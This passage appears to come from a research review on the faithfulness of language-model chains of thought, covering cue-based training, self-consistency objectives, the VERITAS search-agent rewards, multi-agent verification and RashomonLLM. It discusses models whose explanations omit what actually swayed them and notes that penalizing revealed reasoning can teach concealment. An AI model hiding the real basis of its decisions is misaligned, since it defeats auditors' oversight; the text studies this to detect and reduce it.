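Results were much weaker when the variations were more general. The researchers had a language model write related questions, for instance by turning "most" into "least", and trained on these separately. On two datasets, the advantage of reading the chain over reading only the answer grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3. On two others, predictions improved only because the model's answers became more regular. Training on cues didn't help with the general variations.

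Training helped less with cues that argue against an option, such as a comment calling a choice incorrect. It raised the G-mean from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. Accuracy fell slightly, usually by one or two points, and Hase and Potts think that adding a reward for correct answers would prevent the drop.

The method penalizes a model for a chain of thought that misleads about a cue, but not for following the cue. This matters because penalizing what a chain of thought reveals can teach a model to omit that information while behaving as before.

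### Training for self-consistency

Counterfactual simulation compares the model's behaviour on two inputs, whereas ordinary training scores one output at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train on such comparisons much more widely. Their general objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]$$

where y₁ and y₂ are the model's outputs for two related inputs, and φ is 0 if the outputs fit together and −1 if they don't. When Gemini said that each of two novels was longer than the other, every answer looked reasonable by itself, but the pair would score −1.

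To check a chain of thought, the trainer uses the explanation to choose a second input. For example, if a model refuses a loan "because the applicant earns less than £30,000", the trainer raises the income to £35,000 and asks again. If the model still refuses, and the new chain contains no other reason, the first explanation probably didn't describe how the model made its decision.

Training can fix a mismatch between a model's explanations and its decisions by changing the explanations, which Pres and colleagues call self-description, or by changing the decisions, which they call self-alignment. They welcome both, but the two are very different for an auditor. If a model falsely said it used income and is then trained to use it, its explanations now match its decisions, but its explanation of last year's refusals is still false.

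This test also varies only the factors mentioned in the chain, so if the applicant's postcode decided the case but was never mentioned, the test would miss it. Hase and Potts's training catches such omissions, but only for cues that the experimenter thought to plant. A developer who wants to cover both faults would need both tests.

Pres and colleagues present no new experiments. They note that a model could become consistent by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they would combine the objective with ordinary training for helpfulness. They also note that consistency might reduce accuracy somewhat, and they cite Africa and Mani, who found that consistency training can worsen sycophancy in models built to study it.

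Another objection is that the proposal only moves the difficulty, because somebody has to define φ. They answer that judging whether two responses fit together is easier than writing a good response, and that language models can do the judging. That seems right for two contradictory answers about novels, but it is less convincing for explanations, where the judge must decide whether a chain accounts for a change in behaviour. Earlier sections showed how far judges can differ on such questions.

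### Rewarding each link in a search agent's reasoning

A search agent already combines retrieval with a chain of thought, and Zhou and colleagues found that the failure can occur where the two connect. They defined three links: a search query should follow from the thinking before it, the thinking after a search should use the results, and the final answer should follow from the last piece of thinking.

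On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that Search-R1's thinking made proper use of its search results only 56% of the time, compared with 59% for the best agent. One variant of Search-R1 had the highest accuracy in the comparison on Natural Questions, at 48.8%, but the key words of its answer appeared in its last piece of thinking in only 3.2% of cases. Because the agents were trained on final answers, they were free to ignore the retrieved evidence in their written thinking.

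Zhou and colleagues then trained an agent with a method they call VERITAS, which adds rewards for these links to the usual reward for a right answer. Compared with Search-R1, it improved the use of search results by about 14% and the link from thinking to answer by about 7.7%. They describe its accuracy as better than before in one place and comparable in another, so the extra rewards don't seem to have reduced it.

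All three links connect one piece of text to another, so an agent that remembers the answer from its training could satisfy every criterion by searching anyway and summarising the results to fit that answer. VERITAS makes the record more coherent and easier to follow, but it doesn't show whether the evidence determined the answer.

### Adding agents to check the reasoning

Sanwal suggests dividing the work in each layer of Layered Chain-of-Thought among separate agents, with one to reason, one to verify and one to ask the user for missing details. In his medical example, someone has had a fever, a sore throat and fatigue for eight days. An ordinary chain of thought calls it a viral infection and recommends rest. The layered system looks up local health data, finds a high rate of strep throat and advises seeing a doctor.

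If the system works as described, the health data are a real cause of the new advice, and the explanation can cite them. But Sanwal's evidence is thin. He gives only illustrative examples and a chart of error rates over 1,000 tasks, without describing the model, the tasks or the scoring. He also says that the layers improve faithfulness because someone can confirm or refute each step, but this tests whether the steps are true, not whether they are faithful.

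The extra agents also add handovers where reasons can get lost. For example, the verifier may remove a false claim in the first layer, and a later summary may then leave out the reason for the correction. Sanwal notes the added cost and the need for coordination, but not this risk.

### Using the explanation to make the prediction

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) describes a combination with better evidence. Its system, RashomonLLM, uses tables of data to predict outcomes such as which customers will leave a bank. An explanation agent writes plain-language rules from past cases, and a prediction agent applies them to new cases. A reflection agent then revises the rules based on the wrong predictions, and the cycle repeats.

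The system runs this cycle about 50 times, with differently worded instructions and some of the data columns hidden. It keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the resulting explanations. This removes oddities of a single run, but also any real pattern that appears in fewer than half of the runs.

Li also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives the share of correct predictions about the bank's customers and about whether users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, would click on a live stream.

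| Version | Bank customers | Live-stream clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without an explanation | 90.3% | 65.0% |
| Reflection, but only a single pass | 73.6% | 68.9% |
| Repeated cycle without reflection | 83.8% | 75.1% |
| Repeated cycle with an irrelevant explanation | not tested | 71.1% |
| Full system | 92.1% | 77.1% |

For the bank's customers, adding an unrevised explanation made the predictions much less accurate than giving none. This is good evidence that the predictions depended on the explanation. Few of the other methods discussed here have shown such a dependence so clearly.

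Li uses a comparison with an irrelevant explanation to argue that the gain comes from what the explanation says and not from the extra words. But some of the six-point difference is probably harm caused by the irrelevant explanation, because the prompt instructs the prediction agent to rely strictly on the patterns it receives, and irrelevant patterns may mislead it.

Reflection did remove one false reason. The first explanation for the live streams used the price of a user's phone to help predict clicks. When given its errors, the system dropped that rule and relied on how often users had clicked before, and accuracy on a validation set rose from 66.8% to 74.7%. The system dropped the rule because it predicted badly. If expensive phones had coincided with frequent clicking in the data without affecting it, the rule would have predicted well and could have stayed.

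Li counts an explanation as faithful if it matches the real relationships between the columns and the outcome. Such an explanation is true of the data, but it may not describe how the model reached a given prediction. The system reduces this problem by giving the explanation to the prediction agent as a list of rules. This makes part of the computation readable, but the agent is itself a language model, and it may weigh the rules and a customer's record in ways that can't be seen from the rules or its answer.

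### Telling a removed failure from a moved one

Whenever a developer adds a component, the final explanation alone can't show whether a failure has reappeared elsewhere in the process. The developer can check by planting a cue at the start, recording every text that passes between the components, and looking for the cue in each of those texts as well as in the final explanation. The table lists the places where a failure seems most likely to reappear.

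| Added component | What it can remove | Where the failure may reappear |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval for a chain of thought | Invented facts | Thinking that ignores the retrieved text |
| Solver | Written steps that the answer doesn't depend on | The choice of program |
| Verifying agent | False partial conclusions | Summaries between agents, or errors that both models share |
| Reflection agent | Reasons that predict badly | Reasons that predict well by coincidence |

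Suppose that 100 answers are swayed by a planted cue, and 60 of their explanations omit it. A developer adds a verifying agent, and the number of false claims falls by half, but 60 explanations still omit the cue. The agent has reduced hallucination but not unfaithfulness. If the reasoning agent's own text now omits the cue in only 20 cases, at least 40 of the 60 omissions arise in the handovers between agents.

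The developer should also compare the system with a single model given the same amount of computation, because several agents make more calls and may do better for that reason alone. None of the combined systems described here has been tested this way from end to end.
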